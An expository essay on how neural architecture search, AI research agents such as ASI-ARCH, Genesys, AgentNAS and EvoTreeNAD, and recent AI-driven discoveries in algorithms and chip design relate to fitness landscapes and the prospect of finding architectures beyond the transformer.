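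- van Stein, Wang and Bäck (2020), in *Neural Network Design*, trained 1,000 random networks, narrowed the range of each setting to what the best 50 had in common, and trained 1,000 more. On handwritten digits, all but two of the new networks were close to perfect. They describe the narrowed landscape as "very rugged but also robust", because scores moved up and down constantly but only by small amounts.

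The two descriptions are compatible because a landscape can have thousands of local optima and still be easy to search if nearly all of its valleys are shallow. Shallow valleys behave almost like plateaus, as they do in the genetic models.

### Random search and the value of a clever method

Picking designs at random works fairly well in a space where most designs are good. On NAS-Bench-101, Ying and colleagues found that the best methods, including an evolutionary one, pulled ahead of random search only after training about 25 architectures. They reached random search's final result about five times as fast and kept improving. Random search was unlikely to find the very best cells, since only about one random draw in 50,000 hits one, but its results came close because so many other cells were nearly as good.

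Elaborate search methods looked less effective outside the benchmarks. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci reported in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2020) that many search methods struggled to beat the average architecture in their own search space. Details of the training procedure often made more difference than the architecture. Much of the earlier progress credited to NAS algorithms had come from better search spaces and better training.

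In NAS-Bench-101, Ying and colleagues compared two versions of the same evolutionary algorithm. The elitist version removed the worst member of the population in each round, and the other removed the oldest, even if it was the best. Removing the oldest worked better. Removing old designs may free the population from local optima, or it may only eliminate designs that survived because of a lucky score. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

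### People chose the spaces

The main objection to all this evidence is that people put the good ideas into the spaces before any search began. Ying and colleagues chose their limits on nodes and connections so that cells like those of ResNet and Inception, two successful human designs, would fit. Dong and Yang used four nodes because a ResNet-like cell needs four. They also built ResNet's main invention, connections that skip over layers, into the fixed outer structure, so even the worst cells benefit from it.

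These benchmarks map designs close to one that people had already found, so it is not surprising that the landscape is smooth. Weinreich and colleagues' enzyme study had a similar weakness. Neither benchmark includes attention as an operation, so no path through either one leads to a transformer.

Another assumption is that the same training settings suit every architecture. Ying and colleagues trained them all with one set of hyperparameters, chosen because it worked well on average for 50 random cells. On a smaller benchmark where they could check, this hardly changed the order of the designs, and the rank correlation with individually tuned scores was 0.92. But those designs were all similar. An unfamiliar kind of network might need quite different settings, and with the shared ones it could appear to be at the bottom of a fitness valley when it is only badly tuned.

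### Searches that assume less

A better test removes some of the human choices. AutoML-Zero (Real, Liang and colleagues at Google, 2020) went furthest in this direction. It evolved whole learning programs from empty ones, using basic mathematical operations such as adding and multiplying numbers, vectors and matrices. The search had no built-in description of a neural network, but it found two-layer networks and backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's weights. It later found some refinements, such as averaging the weights over training.

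This is evidence that evolution can find a large idea without being given it in advance. Half of a learning rule is often useless, so the search probably had to cross plateaus and perhaps valleys. But it rediscovered ideas that people had found decades earlier, and it used tasks small enough to test huge numbers of programs. Good programs were so rare that random search fell further behind evolution as the tasks got harder. But random search nearly kept up on the benchmarks, which suggests that their designers had already done much of the work.

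In 2019, So, Liang and Le at Google used evolution to search for a better transformer in a space of more than 10¹⁰⁰ designs, starting from the transformer itself. The result, the *Evolved Transformer*, matched the translation quality of the large original transformer with about 38% fewer parameters (weights). Starting from random designs instead produced clearly worse models.

*Primer* (So et al., 2021) searched over lower-level operations, again starting from a transformer. It found that most of the gain came from two small edits, squaring the output of one function and adding a short convolution inside attention. At one model size, these reduced the compute needed to train a language model to the same quality by a factor of four. Both searches produced better transformers rather than a replacement for the transformer, but starting from a transformer made that result much more likely.

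In 2024, Ericsson and colleagues built einspace, a search space defined by a grammar, much as a language's grammar defines its possible sentences. It contains convolutional networks, transformers and many architectures nobody has tried. They reported that searches from scratch could find competitive architectures, but that starting from strong human designs consistently gave large improvements. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, compared some of these results with newer ones of their own. The table gives error rates, in percent, on three tasks: identifying a language from encoded words, classifying images tiled from smaller photographs, and predicting the results of chess games from the board.

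| Search | Language | Tiled images | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no search | 7.84 | 52.87 | 40.65 |
| einspace, 1,000 random designs | 12.99 | 69.10 | 38.54 |
| einspace, 500 designs evolved from ResNet-18 | 3.16 | 39.35 | 39.69 |
| Newer space written by a language model, 160 random designs | 0.46 | 11.28 | 33.51 |

On two of the three tasks, none of 1,000 random designs from einspace matched an ordinary human network. Evolution starting from that network improved on it every time, with half as many trials. On chess, the third task, random search did slightly better than evolution, so starting from a human design isn't always an advantage.

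A thousand trials is very few for a space this large. The comparison mostly shows that good designs are rare and that people had found some. It doesn't show how many better designs lie far from the human ones. A search that starts from ResNet explores the area around ResNet, and a random search with this budget has little chance of finding an isolated peak. Testing for distant peaks would require long searches from many different starting points.

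### Adding parts without changing what a network computes

Some valleys exist only because a new part is untrained. Inserting a layer with random weights into a working network scrambles the signal and makes the score collapse, even if the larger network would be better after training. In *Net2Net* (2015), Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens showed how to avoid this by enlarging a trained network without changing its output.

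Suppose one unit in a layer sends its value to the next layer with a weight of 6. To widen the layer, copy the unit and give each copy a weight of 3. The next layer receives the same total as before. To deepen the network, insert a layer whose weights make it pass on its input unchanged. In both cases the score stays the same at first, and further training can then put the extra capacity to use. (The copies need a little random noise, or training would keep them identical.)

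In landscape terms, this makes the first step level instead of downward, which turns the valley into a plateau. In the worked genetic example, that change made the crossing about 30 times as fast. Another common trick is to multiply a new part's output by a number that starts at zero, so that the part has no effect until training raises the number. A researcher could use this trick to add attention to a trained recurrent network without immediately losing accuracy.

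The method removes the valley that comes from untrained parts, but a larger change can still face a valley if the half-finished design is worse even after full training. The method also helps only if the search keeps the old weights, and the benchmarks above train each design from scratch. The extra parts also take time to compute, so in a loop like Karpathy's, which trains for a fixed five minutes, a network that computes the same thing more slowly would usually get a worse score.

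Removing a part is harder than adding one. A trained recurrent network depends on its recurrence, so deleting it changes the output. A designer could add attention scaled by a weight that starts at zero, train until the network relies mostly on attention, and then gradually remove the recurrence. This would avoid the fitness valley, like switch C in the earlier example. But training may not shift the network's reliance to attention, because the recurrence already works well enough.

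### What has changed since 2025

In older methods, people wrote the search space and an algorithm searched it. Language models can now write the space. Jeong and colleagues have a model design a network for the task and then list alternatives for each of its parts. A conventional algorithm then looks for the best combination. The last row of the table above comes from a space made this way. A sample of 160 random designs from it beat a sample of 1,000 from einspace on all three tasks, by a factor of six on the tiled images.

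Part of that difference comes from the training settings, which the language model also chose. When Jeong and colleagues retrained their final networks with einspace's settings, the networks still beat einspace's best on four of six tasks. On the tiled images, their error was 18%, compared with 37% for einspace's best.

Inside these new spaces, random search again did about as well as evolution, and each won on three of the six tasks. The old finding from the benchmarks still holds, though a language model now does much of what the designers of NAS-Bench-101 did. Searching the space brought modest gains over the language model's first design. Over ten repeats, the improvement was significant on three of the six tasks. On the tiled images, for example, the error rate fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. These are small tasks run on single graphics cards, and the study did not test architectures for large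 language models.

The choice of alternatives also limits what a search can discover. For a fluid-flow problem, three language models proposed the same known type of network, which works on waves of different frequencies. In one model's space, every alternative for the central operation mixed information in the same way, so the search had nothing useful to choose. Another model's space included a simpler version of the operation, and the search improved the network by picking it. On the chess task, the three models began with quite different networks, including a convolutional network and a transformer. The search added useful parts to each, such as gates that control how much of a signal passes through, but it did not change their basic types. The convolutional network, for example, did not gain global attention.

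## AI research agents that design neural networks

Jeong and colleagues had a language model write a search space, which a conventional algorithm then searched. An AI research agent also does the search itself, so in principle it can move any distance from its starting design. Several groups have now published long runs, and the designs they found are mostly good variations on known ones. It is less clear whether the cause is the fitness landscape, the language models or the way people set up the searches.

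### ASI-ARCH: 1,773 experiments from one starting design

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASI-ARCH, a group of language-model agents that started from a network called DeltaNet. DeltaNet uses linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory instead of comparing every pair of positions, so the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the text's length. People designed DeltaNet and later improved it by adding a gate that can clear old information from the memory (Gated DeltaNet).

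Each round of the search goes roughly like this:

1. The system picks one of the ten best designs so far as the parent. It also shows the agent four designs from the next forty as examples.
2. The agent reads summaries of earlier experiments, proposes a change and writes the code. Automatic checks reject proposals that repeat an old idea, need too much computation or let the network see the words it is supposed to predict.
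3. A small network with the new design, about 20 million parameters, trains on a billion tokens (pieces of words). If the code crashes, the agent gets the error log and has to fix the bug.
4. Another agent analyses the result, looks up related findings in a library of human research and stores both for later rounds.

The score used to select parent designs is (*L* + *B* + *J*)/3. *L* and *B* measure improvement over DeltaNet in training loss and benchmark results, respectively, each mapped to a range from 0 to 1. *J* is a language model's rating of the design on the same range.

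The search took 1,773 experiments and 20,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor). Liu and colleagues then retrained promising designs with 340 million parameters and reported 105 of them as state of the art, all of which did better on the benchmarks than both DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. They trained five of the 105 again with 1.3 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens. The best design's average benchmark score was 0.97 points above DeltaNet's, compared with 0.34 points above for Mamba2, a well-known human-designed alternative.

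This is a real improvement, but the comparison somewhat overstates it. The search selected designs partly by their performance on samples from the same benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used to report the results. The new designs are also slower. At 1.3 billion parameters, the five finalists processed 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second in training than DeltaNet, so DeltaNet could have trained on about 20% to 50% more text in the same time.

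The gains also shrank as the models grew. At 20 million parameters, a typical winner's training loss was about 0.16 below Gated DeltaNet's. At 340 million, the typical lead was about 0.05. The design with the largest lead at the small size, 0.26, led by only 0.03 at the larger one. These results suggest that many of the 105 designs would matter less in a large model, though this isn't a clean test of scaling because both sizes trained on the same amount of text.

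### How far the winners moved

The two designs that Liu and colleagues illustrate in the paper both keep DeltaNet's memory rule and run extra branches beside it, mostly convolutions of different lengths. A gate sets how much each branch contributes. Most of the 105 designs have "Gate", "Router" or "Fusion" in their names. The researchers extracted more than 5,000 mentions of components from the agents' explanations and found that the winners relied on gating and convolutions even more consistently than the other designs did. Exotic ideas, such as mechanisms borrowed from physics, rarely appeared among the winners.

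Liu and colleagues also sorted the ideas behind the designs by where they came from:

| Source of the idea | All other designs | The 105 winners |
|---|---|---|
| Human research papers | 51.9% | 48.6% |
| Analysis of the system's own experiments | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Neither | 10.4% | 6.6% |

Original ideas were rare, and even rarer among the winners. Liu and colleagues write that "that is exactly the behavior one would want" in such a specialized field. They are probably right if the goal is steady improvement. But testing 20-million-parameter networks on a billion tokens favours ideas that already work well in small networks, so original ideas may have done badly partly because nobody had tuned them yet.

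The setup also limited how far the search could go. The instructions called for bold changes instead of tweaks, but they ruled out the quadratic attention that ordinary transformers use and required each new layer to fit into DeltaNet's place in the code. ASI-ARCH therefore couldn't have rediscovered the transformer or found a replacement for it.

Only the ten best designs can become parents, so a half-finished design in a fitness valley usually has no descendants. The judge's score could in principle help, because a high score for an interesting design can make up for a small loss in performance. But the scale runs from 1 to 10, with DeltaNet at 5 and Gated DeltaNet at 10, so a radical new design can't score higher than one that adds a gate, as people had already done.

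ASI-ARCH discards any design whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because the likely explanation is a bug that lets the network see the answers. That explanation is probably right nearly every time, but the rule would also have discarded a real architectural jump of that size. DeltaNet's own loss falls by 23% as it grows from 20 to 340 million parameters, which implies that a 10% reduction is about what tripling the network's size would achieve.

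### What changed after the first version

The first version of *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* called ASI-ARCH the "first demonstration of Artificial Superintelligence for AI research" and compared its discoveries to a famous surprising move by AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Jimmc414, who posted the paper to an online forum, thought the result could approach the importance of the transformer if others could reproduce it. Another user, yorwba, replied that if the breakthrough had been on AlphaGo's level, someone other than the researchers would have made the comparison.

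That version also announced a "scaling law for scientific discovery", because the number of state-of-the-art designs rose linearly with computing time. That number could keep rising even if the best design never improved again. It includes every design that scores above a fixed threshold, and once a search has found one such design, it can produce many near-copies that also qualify.

The revision dropped one of the first version's 106 designs and has a calmer tone. More usefully, it added measurements of speed and memory, repeat runs, and a test of whether the lessons carry over to other networks. Rules that the system drew from its DeltaNet experiments improved three other human-designed networks by 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points. The network most like DeltaNet gained the most.

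The repeat runs used a newer language model and stopped after 120 results. Two of them ended with similar best scores. In the first of these, the best score did not improve between the 20th and 100th results, then rose noticeably by the 120th. This looks like a population stuck at a local optimum until it crossed a fitness valley, but luck with a few dozen proposals would produce the same pattern, and a third of the score is the judge's opinion.

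### Three systems with more freedom

Other groups have given their agents more freedom. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI and Dartmouth College, describes Genesys, which starts from a library of 297 papers and a collection of known language models, including an ordinary transformer and Mamba2. An agent can rewrite one part of a design, combine parts of two designs or write a new block (the unit that a language model repeats many times) from scratch. The block only has to be trainable, give an output of the same shape as its input and never use later parts of the text. A second agent reviews each proposal for quality and novelty before anyone uses computing power on it.

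Genesys produced 1,162 new designs and trained 1,062 of them, starting at 14 million parameters and training fewer designs at each larger size, up to 350 million. The best ones beat comparable human designs, including GPT-2 and Mamba2, on six of nine benchmarks. They are competitive at a small size, but this is a much smaller advance than the transformer made over recurrent networks.

Writing the code was a major obstacle. When Cheng and colleagues had the agents build each design piece by piece, with a check after each one, the share of attempts that produced a valid design was about 86 percentage points higher than when a model wrote the whole block at once. For a design with many new parts, *q* (the chance that one proposal contains the whole right combination) therefore depends heavily on how the code is written and checked.

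Jeong and colleagues' AgentNAS starts with whatever network its language model first proposes. The model can try completely different networks for up to 160 experiments. It then writes a search space covering up to 20 parts of the best one, and the conventional algorithm searches that space for another 160 experiments. The resulting networks beat the expert-designed ones on all ten tasks for which the benchmark includes one, though sometimes narrowly and with only one run per task. AgentNAS had the best result on 11 of the 17 tasks. The 17 runs cost $988, including $220 for the language model.

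Most of the improvement came from the free first phase. On the tiled images from the previous section, the model's first network had an error rate of about 70%. Tuning only its training settings reduced that to 57%, whereas letting the model change the architecture as well reduced it to 11%. So language models can jump between very different designs when those designs are familiar. After the first phase, the model's proposals stopped helping much, and on several tasks switching to the conventional algorithm gave better results than letting the model continue.

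*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents no starting network and no list of parts. The system keeps every design it has tested, including the poor ones, in a family tree. To choose what to develop next, it starts at the root of the tree. If the current design has room for another child, the agents write one. Otherwise the system moves to the child whose best few descendants have the highest average score. Because it starts from the root every time, it can return to a branch it had neglected.

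On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that the older benchmarks used, the best network had an error rate of 2.05%. The search took 0.63 GPU-days. An evolutionary search published in 2019 took 3,150 GPU-days and reached an error rate of 2.55%, although hardware and training methods have improved a lot since then.

EvoTreeNAD's selection rule is a rare direct test of whether it pays to keep worse designs. Yu and colleagues compared four strategies, with three runs of 100 designs each:

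| Strategy | Average accuracy of the best design |
|---|---|
| Keep all branches, judge each by its best descendants | 97.25% |
| Always continue from the best new child | 96.77% |
| Write 100 unrelated designs | 96.71% |
| Keep all branches, judge each by its average descendant | 96.32% |

All three runs of the first strategy beat the best run of any other. Many successful lines of descent got worse for a while before they got better, as they would when crossing a fitness valley. The second strategy could also pass through worse designs, because it continues from the best new child even if the parent was better, but it couldn't return to earlier branches. The experiment therefore shows the value of returning to neglected branches, but not whether the valleys were unavoidable. Judging branches by their average was the worst strategy, probably because the failures that exploration produces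 lower a branch's average.

In the third row, a language model that learned nothing from its experiments came within about half a percentage point of the full system. Yu and colleagues hid the names of the datasets from the agents, but the model had still been trained on text about decades of image networks. Even with an empty starting point, it therefore had much more prior knowledge to draw on than AutoML-Zero, which had to evolve a neural network out of basic arithmetic.

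| System | Starting point | What can change | Compared with human designs | Size or cost of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-ARCH | DeltaNet | One type of layer, without quadratic attention | 0.97 points above DeltaNet | 20,000 GPU-hours |
| Genesys | Several known language models | The repeated block | Ahead on 6 of 9 benchmarks | 1,062 designs trained |
| AgentNAS | The model's own first proposal | Everything, then up to 20 parts | Ahead of experts on 10 of 10 tasks | $988 for 17 tasks |
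| EvoTreeNAD | Nothing | Everything | 96% accuracy on tissue images, against 91% for the best ResNet | 0.63 GPU-days for CIFAR-10 |

The two systems with the most freedom worked on small tasks, mostly image classification, where a full experiment takes little compute. A new architecture would matter most for AI progress in language models, where both systems began from human designs.

### Do agents mostly propose what they have read?

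Gates and convolutions may recur because language models keep proposing familiar parts, or because those parts work. Telling these explanations apart requires changing how designs are proposed while keeping the rest of the search the same, as Yoshimura and colleagues did. Each of their searches started from a small image network and tested 100 designs, training each design for one pass through the data.

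| How the search chose its changes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| No changes (the starting network) | 24.2% |
| The language model rewrites the code | 28.6% |
| The language model chooses an edit from a structured menu | 33.4% |
| The same, with ideas from research papers | 35.0% |
| An algorithm chooses the kind and place of the edit, and the model fills in the details | 36.2% |
| The same, and the algorithm favours kinds of edit that have worked | 40.8% |

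When the language model planned everything, progress levelled off early. The search improved when an algorithm forced it to explore options the model wouldn't have chosen. This supports the claim that the model's choices are biased, but only part of the improvement came from diversity. The rise from 36.2% to 40.8% came from learning which kinds of edit improve results and repeating them.

A bigger reservation is that the experiment used Qwen3-8B, a language model that is tiny by current standards. A stronger model may know more patterns and choose among them better, or it may rely on them just as heavily. This experiment doesn't show which.

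Enforced diversity helped the search get out of a small design space. Under the size limits and training procedure of NAS-Bench-201, Yoshimura and colleagues reached 77.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after 500 designs, while the best of the benchmark's 15,625 cells reaches 73.5%. That cell was therefore no longer a peak once the search could use other parts. Those parts came from about 1,400 modules that the system had extracted from four public code libraries. The algorithm can combine this existing code in unusual ways, but it depends heavily on having it. With only basic modules available, accuracy in the experiment above fell from 40.8% to 33.2%.

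Another approach is to train the model to change the designs it tends to produce. In *From Memorization to Creativity*, Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter coding model write image networks, then trained it on those that learned quickly and were not near-copies of earlier ones. They repeated this 22 times, adding 455 new networks to the training set. The average accuracy of a new network after one pass through the data rose from 28% to about 50%.

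The improvement levelled off after about 18 rounds. The filter compares the text of the code and rejects a network only if it is about 90% the same as an earlier one, so two programs that contain the same idea can easily both pass. Because Khalid and colleagues restricted the model to standard operations and kept only networks that did well after one pass, the training rewards variety among networks that learn quickly. It would teach a model to avoid designs that look worse at first.

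### Choosing experiments well

The systems above mostly used language models from 2025 or small open ones, and language models' ability to choose experiments has improved quickly since. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight open-ended tasks, including choosing training data, training language models and making models resistant to hostile prompts. To separate judgement from programming skill, it has the model under test describe an experiment in words and a second model, the same in every test, write the code and report the results. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor.

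Twenty-four experts with relevant research experience, at least two per task, worked under the same rules and without AI help in designing experiments. The best expert attempt on each task was the baseline. If that expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model counts as twice as efficient.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The uncertainty is large because there were only eight tasks (the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37), but even the low end of the interval puts the model ahead of the experts. The comparison also favors the experts, since it compares the models' typical attempt with the best human attempt.

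A model with this skill would waste fewer experiments in a loop like ASI-ARCH. It might also abandon fewer good ideas after a bad first result. In the earlier arithmetic, better judgement raises *q* for combinations that the model can reason about.

TasteVal doesn't show whether a model would find a new paradigm. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but they test only the last two. So the model never has to decide that the field is working on the wrong kind of network. The tasks also have quick feedback and clear scores by design, whereas a new architecture may need months of work before it beats the old one.

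The efficiency measure would not show a jump anyway. Once a model passes the expert's final score, its efficiency depends only on how soon it got there, so a result ten times better than the expert's counts the same as one slightly better. Jaffe and Sherburn report a separate measure of the quality of final results. It has kept doubling at the same rate, about every 15 months, while efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

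A model's judgment of research directions is harder to test because there is no score to check it against. Anthropic built the TASTE benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers prefer. Other researchers agree with the preferred answers about 77% of the time, and the best model in the original study did so 60% of the time. Researchers' preferences are a doubtful guide to new paradigms, since a proposal that breaks with current practice may look bad to most researchers.

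### Repeating 2017

A more decisive test would be to train a language model only on data from before the transformer and ask an agent built on it to improve on the LSTM (long short-term memory), the most widely used recurrent network at the time. If the agent arrived at something like the transformer, it would have made a jump that we know was possible.

Some existing experiments partly limit what a language model can recall from its training. Yu and colleagues hid the names of the datasets. On seven of its tasks, AgentNAS gave the language model only the shapes of the inputs and outputs and the method for scoring the network, and the model correctly guessed the subject of just one. These precautions make it harder for a model to recall the answer to a particular task, but its training data still include attention, gates and skip connections.

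The cutoff date determines how much the agent has to invent. Researchers added attention to recurrent translation networks in 2014. An agent with a cutoff in early 2017 would know about attention and would mainly have to realize that the recurrence could be removed. If the cutoff were early 2014, it would have to invent attention as well. Running the experiment with both cutoffs would help separate finding a combination of existing parts from inventing a new part. The enzyme experiments and the architecture benchmarks can't separate the two.

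A success would be easy to interpret if nothing had leaked, but leaks are a serious problem because web pages often carry the wrong date and one sentence about networks without recurrence could reveal the answer. A failure would be more ambiguous because there is much less text from before 2017, particularly code and papers about neural networks, so the model might simply be a poor researcher. The testers would first need to check that it can make ordinary improvements to an LSTM. They would also need many attempts. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt is probably below 1%, but the testers could conclude very little from ten failures.

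The same test could measure how much fitness valleys matter. One group of agents would follow Karpathy's rule and keep only improvements, and another would be free to keep working on designs that score worse. If both groups found the transformer equally often, there was probably a path of steady improvements leading to it. If only the second group found it, there was a fitness valley in the way, at least for agents that change one thing at a time.

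Even the choice of score could decide the result. The transformer's advantage on parallel hardware would show up if every design got the same training time, but not if every design got the same amount of text. Someone who knows the answer could unintentionally bias the test either way, so it would be better to fix the rules in advance and apply them to several past breakthroughs.

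## AI discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and chip design

A test that places an agent in 2017 would show whether it can repeat a leap that people have already made. AI has recently made new leaps in mathematics, algorithms and chip design, including some on problems where experts had made little progress for decades. Success is easier to check in these fields than in neural network design.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

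The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points. Its textbook method takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of work made both methods somewhat faster, but nobody could lower the exponents, and computer scientists came to assume that nobody ever would. They called these assumptions the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses, and used them as evidence that many other problems are hard too.

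In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude had found. The hypotheses ruled out any reduction in the exponents, however small. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. With a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves about 1% of the steps, and it would save half of them only if *n* had 377 digits. These figures ignore the enormous constant factors, so the algorithms are probably useless in practice for now.

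Both improvements come from one algorithm for multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), one with *N* rows and only *D* columns, the other with *D* rows and *N* columns. Their product has *N*² entries, so computing all of it takes at least *N*² steps. 3SUM and shortest paths need only about *N*²/√*D* of those entries, but computing them one at a time takes *D* steps each, or *N*²√*D* in total. Claude's algorithm takes about *N*²/*D*^0.063 steps, which is less than one step per entry of the full product.

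It starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which repeatedly applies a 1981 identity of Arnold Schönhage's to smaller and smaller blocks. This splitting forms a tree with the multiplications at its leaves. The new idea is to skip every branch that doesn't contribute to any wanted entry. Each wanted entry depends on many leaves, but the entries share most of them, so enough branches can be skipped to make the method work.

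Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success, using a well-known identity from 1990 and other identities. Schönhage's older identity had the right structure.

There is also something like a fitness valley here. Researchers improving Coppersmith's method usually measure how large *D* can be, as a power of *N*, while the full product still takes only about *N*² steps. Their best exponent is 0.321. The modified method reaches only 0.12, so a search that ranked algorithms by this measure would have rejected it.

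An Anthropic employee had asked an internal Claude model to look into open problems in the theory of cryptography, and the model wasn't trying to improve that measure or solve 3SUM. One task was to verify and improve some constructions that are secure only if a problem related to 3SUM is hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical inputs and then for all inputs. It produced 16 million tokens of output with no human input.

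The AI made the leap using ingredients more than 40 years old. People had already proved most of the links between problems that turn one faster algorithm into many. People also did most of the refinement, with help from Claude. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the algorithm and applied it to more problems. They expect better exponents, partly because the links lose much of the saving. The step to shortest paths, for example, keeps only a third of it.

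### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform computes how strongly each of *n* frequencies is present in *n* samples of a signal, such as a sound recording. Doing this directly takes about *n*² operations. The fast Fourier transform, published by James Cooley and John Tukey in 1965, takes about *n* log *n*. For decades nobody knew whether the log *n* factor was necessary.

In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm for the Fourier transform that very slightly lowers the power of the logarithm in the number of steps. In *Faster Fourier Transform*, Cook (2026) calls it faster only "in some VERY theoretical sense". A related algorithm from the same release multiplies two *n*-bit numbers in about *n*(log *n*)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 2⁻¹⁸². Even for numbers with 10⁸⁰ bits, this saves less than one part in 10⁵⁴ compared with *n* log *n* steps.

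Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, nevertheless calls this a huge improvement. Harvey helped to set the previous record of *n* log *n*, which experts widely believed to be optimal. Earlier records had differed from one another by factors smaller than log log *n*, which any positive power of log *n* eventually outgrows. The new algorithm builds directly on Harvey's 2021 algorithm, so the AI started from the best human design.

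Seven weeks later, OpenAI settled the question for the Fourier transform. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the proof counts operations that each form a weighted sum of two earlier values. The transform requires at least on the order of *n*√(log *n*) of these operations, and this number is enough up to an arbitrarily small extra power of the logarithm. The method processes many inputs together. A polynomial predicts almost every output exactly, and a separate calculation corrects the few it gets wrong.

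October's algorithm showed that *n* log *n* wasn't a limit, but the big gain came with November's, which halved the logarithm's exponent. AI supplied most of both steps, although the November paper also credits constructions by online contributors.

The lower bound is rare proof that researchers have reached the top of the fitness landscape. The fast Fourier transform had been the best known method for 61 years even though it was not optimal. No comparable theorem limits how good a neural architecture can be, so when progress on transformers slows, nobody can tell whether they have reached a local optimum or a real limit.

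The practical gain is small here too. Maier estimates that the new method could save at most a factor of four or five on a million samples, ignoring constant factors and data movement. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) finds that most recent AI-discovered algorithms have constant factors too large for any practical problem.

### Jumps, and what experts believed

Whether these results count as jumps depends on the measure. Earlier work had not lowered the 3SUM exponent at all, so no number of years at that rate would have matched even a small reduction. However, the running time of real programs hasn't changed.

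Matrix multiplication is a clearer case because its exponent had already been falling. Volker Strassen lowered it from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2025 it was just under 2.372. OpenAI's model reached 2.25 in October 2026. At the average rate since Strassen's result, that drop would have taken about 16 years, so on this measure it is a jump. In November the model proved that 2.25 can't be improved. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the answer was 2. Experts had therefore overestimated how far this exponent could fall, although they had expected too little improvement in 3SUM.

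In geometry, mathematicians widely believed for decades that a rescaled square grid was close to the best way to place *n* points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A model built by OpenAI disproved this with a construction that has substantially more such pairs for infinitely many values of *n*.

In some of these cases, pessimism may have been as much of an obstacle as a fitness valley, since few people spend years looking for something they think doesn't exist. An AI system can try anyway, because an attempt takes few resources and failure has no career consequences. If AI researchers have similarly given up on some alternatives to the transformer too early, agents could find improvements there without being especially good at crossing valleys.

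### Frostbite: a processor built on an idea from 1990

Chip design is closer to neural network design, since a chip has to perform well on real tasks. In November 2026, the startup Architect Labs announced Frostbite, a general-purpose processor designed by its AI agents. Frostbite has its own instruction set, so existing software won't run on it.

Frostbite uses interaction nets, a model of computation from 1990. A program is a network of nodes, and it runs by repeatedly replacing connected pairs of nodes. The pairs never overlap, so the chip can replace them in any order, or all at once, and get the same result. In an ordinary program, almost any instruction can change any piece of shared data, so the processor has to work out which instructions depend on which while the program runs. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) gives the example of placing five queens on a small chessboard.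 The program needs 3,183 replacements, but the longest chain that has to happen in order is 262 steps, so on average about 12 replacements can run at the same time.

People chose 25 test programs and let the agents tune the design on ten of them. The agents read research papers, compared candidate designs in simple software models and settled on one concept, which they described in a 141-page document. Once they had a first circuit design, many of the document's numbers proved badly wrong, and the team deleted the document. Groups of agents then proposed changes in parallel and tested them on a fast software model of the chip. *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company considered 58 ideas and kept 37.

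Of Frostbite's ideas, 64% were kept, whereas Karpathy's loop kept 20 of 700 changes, or about 3%. Frostbite's ideas were probably larger and better prepared, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. In one unplanned feature that emerged, idle parts of the chip take work from busy neighbours and power down if there is none to take.

The company reports 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional processor core. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) gives reasons for caution. Nobody has manufactured the chip, so the power figures come from models. The conventional core used for comparison is unnamed and fairly simple, similar to those that phones use for background tasks. The advantage was 6.02-fold on the ten programs the agents had tuned for and 3.83-fold on the 15 they hadn't seen. The 3.83-fold figure is the better guide to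 the chip's performance on new programs.

The leap to interaction nets came from the literature, as did Vine, a programming language that compiles to them. Architect Labs says that its agents had no starting design and chose the concept themselves. But people picked the test programs partly to cover different ways of exposing parallel work, which may have favoured a design that is good at finding such work. The 37 changes refined the design, and the 4.59-fold figure measures the combined effect of those changes and the original idea.

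The agents appear to have taken over more of the design since the company's previous chip. For *Redwood* (2026), two human architects wrote the specification and the AI did everything below that level in under two weeks.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is the best-known system that combines language models with evolutionary search. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced it to discover and improve algorithms. A person supplies a working program and a way to score it. Gemini models propose changes to the code, automated tests score the results, and the system picks promising programs to build on next. Because it keeps a collection of programs, it can build on one that isn't the current best, unlike a search that keeps only the best program.

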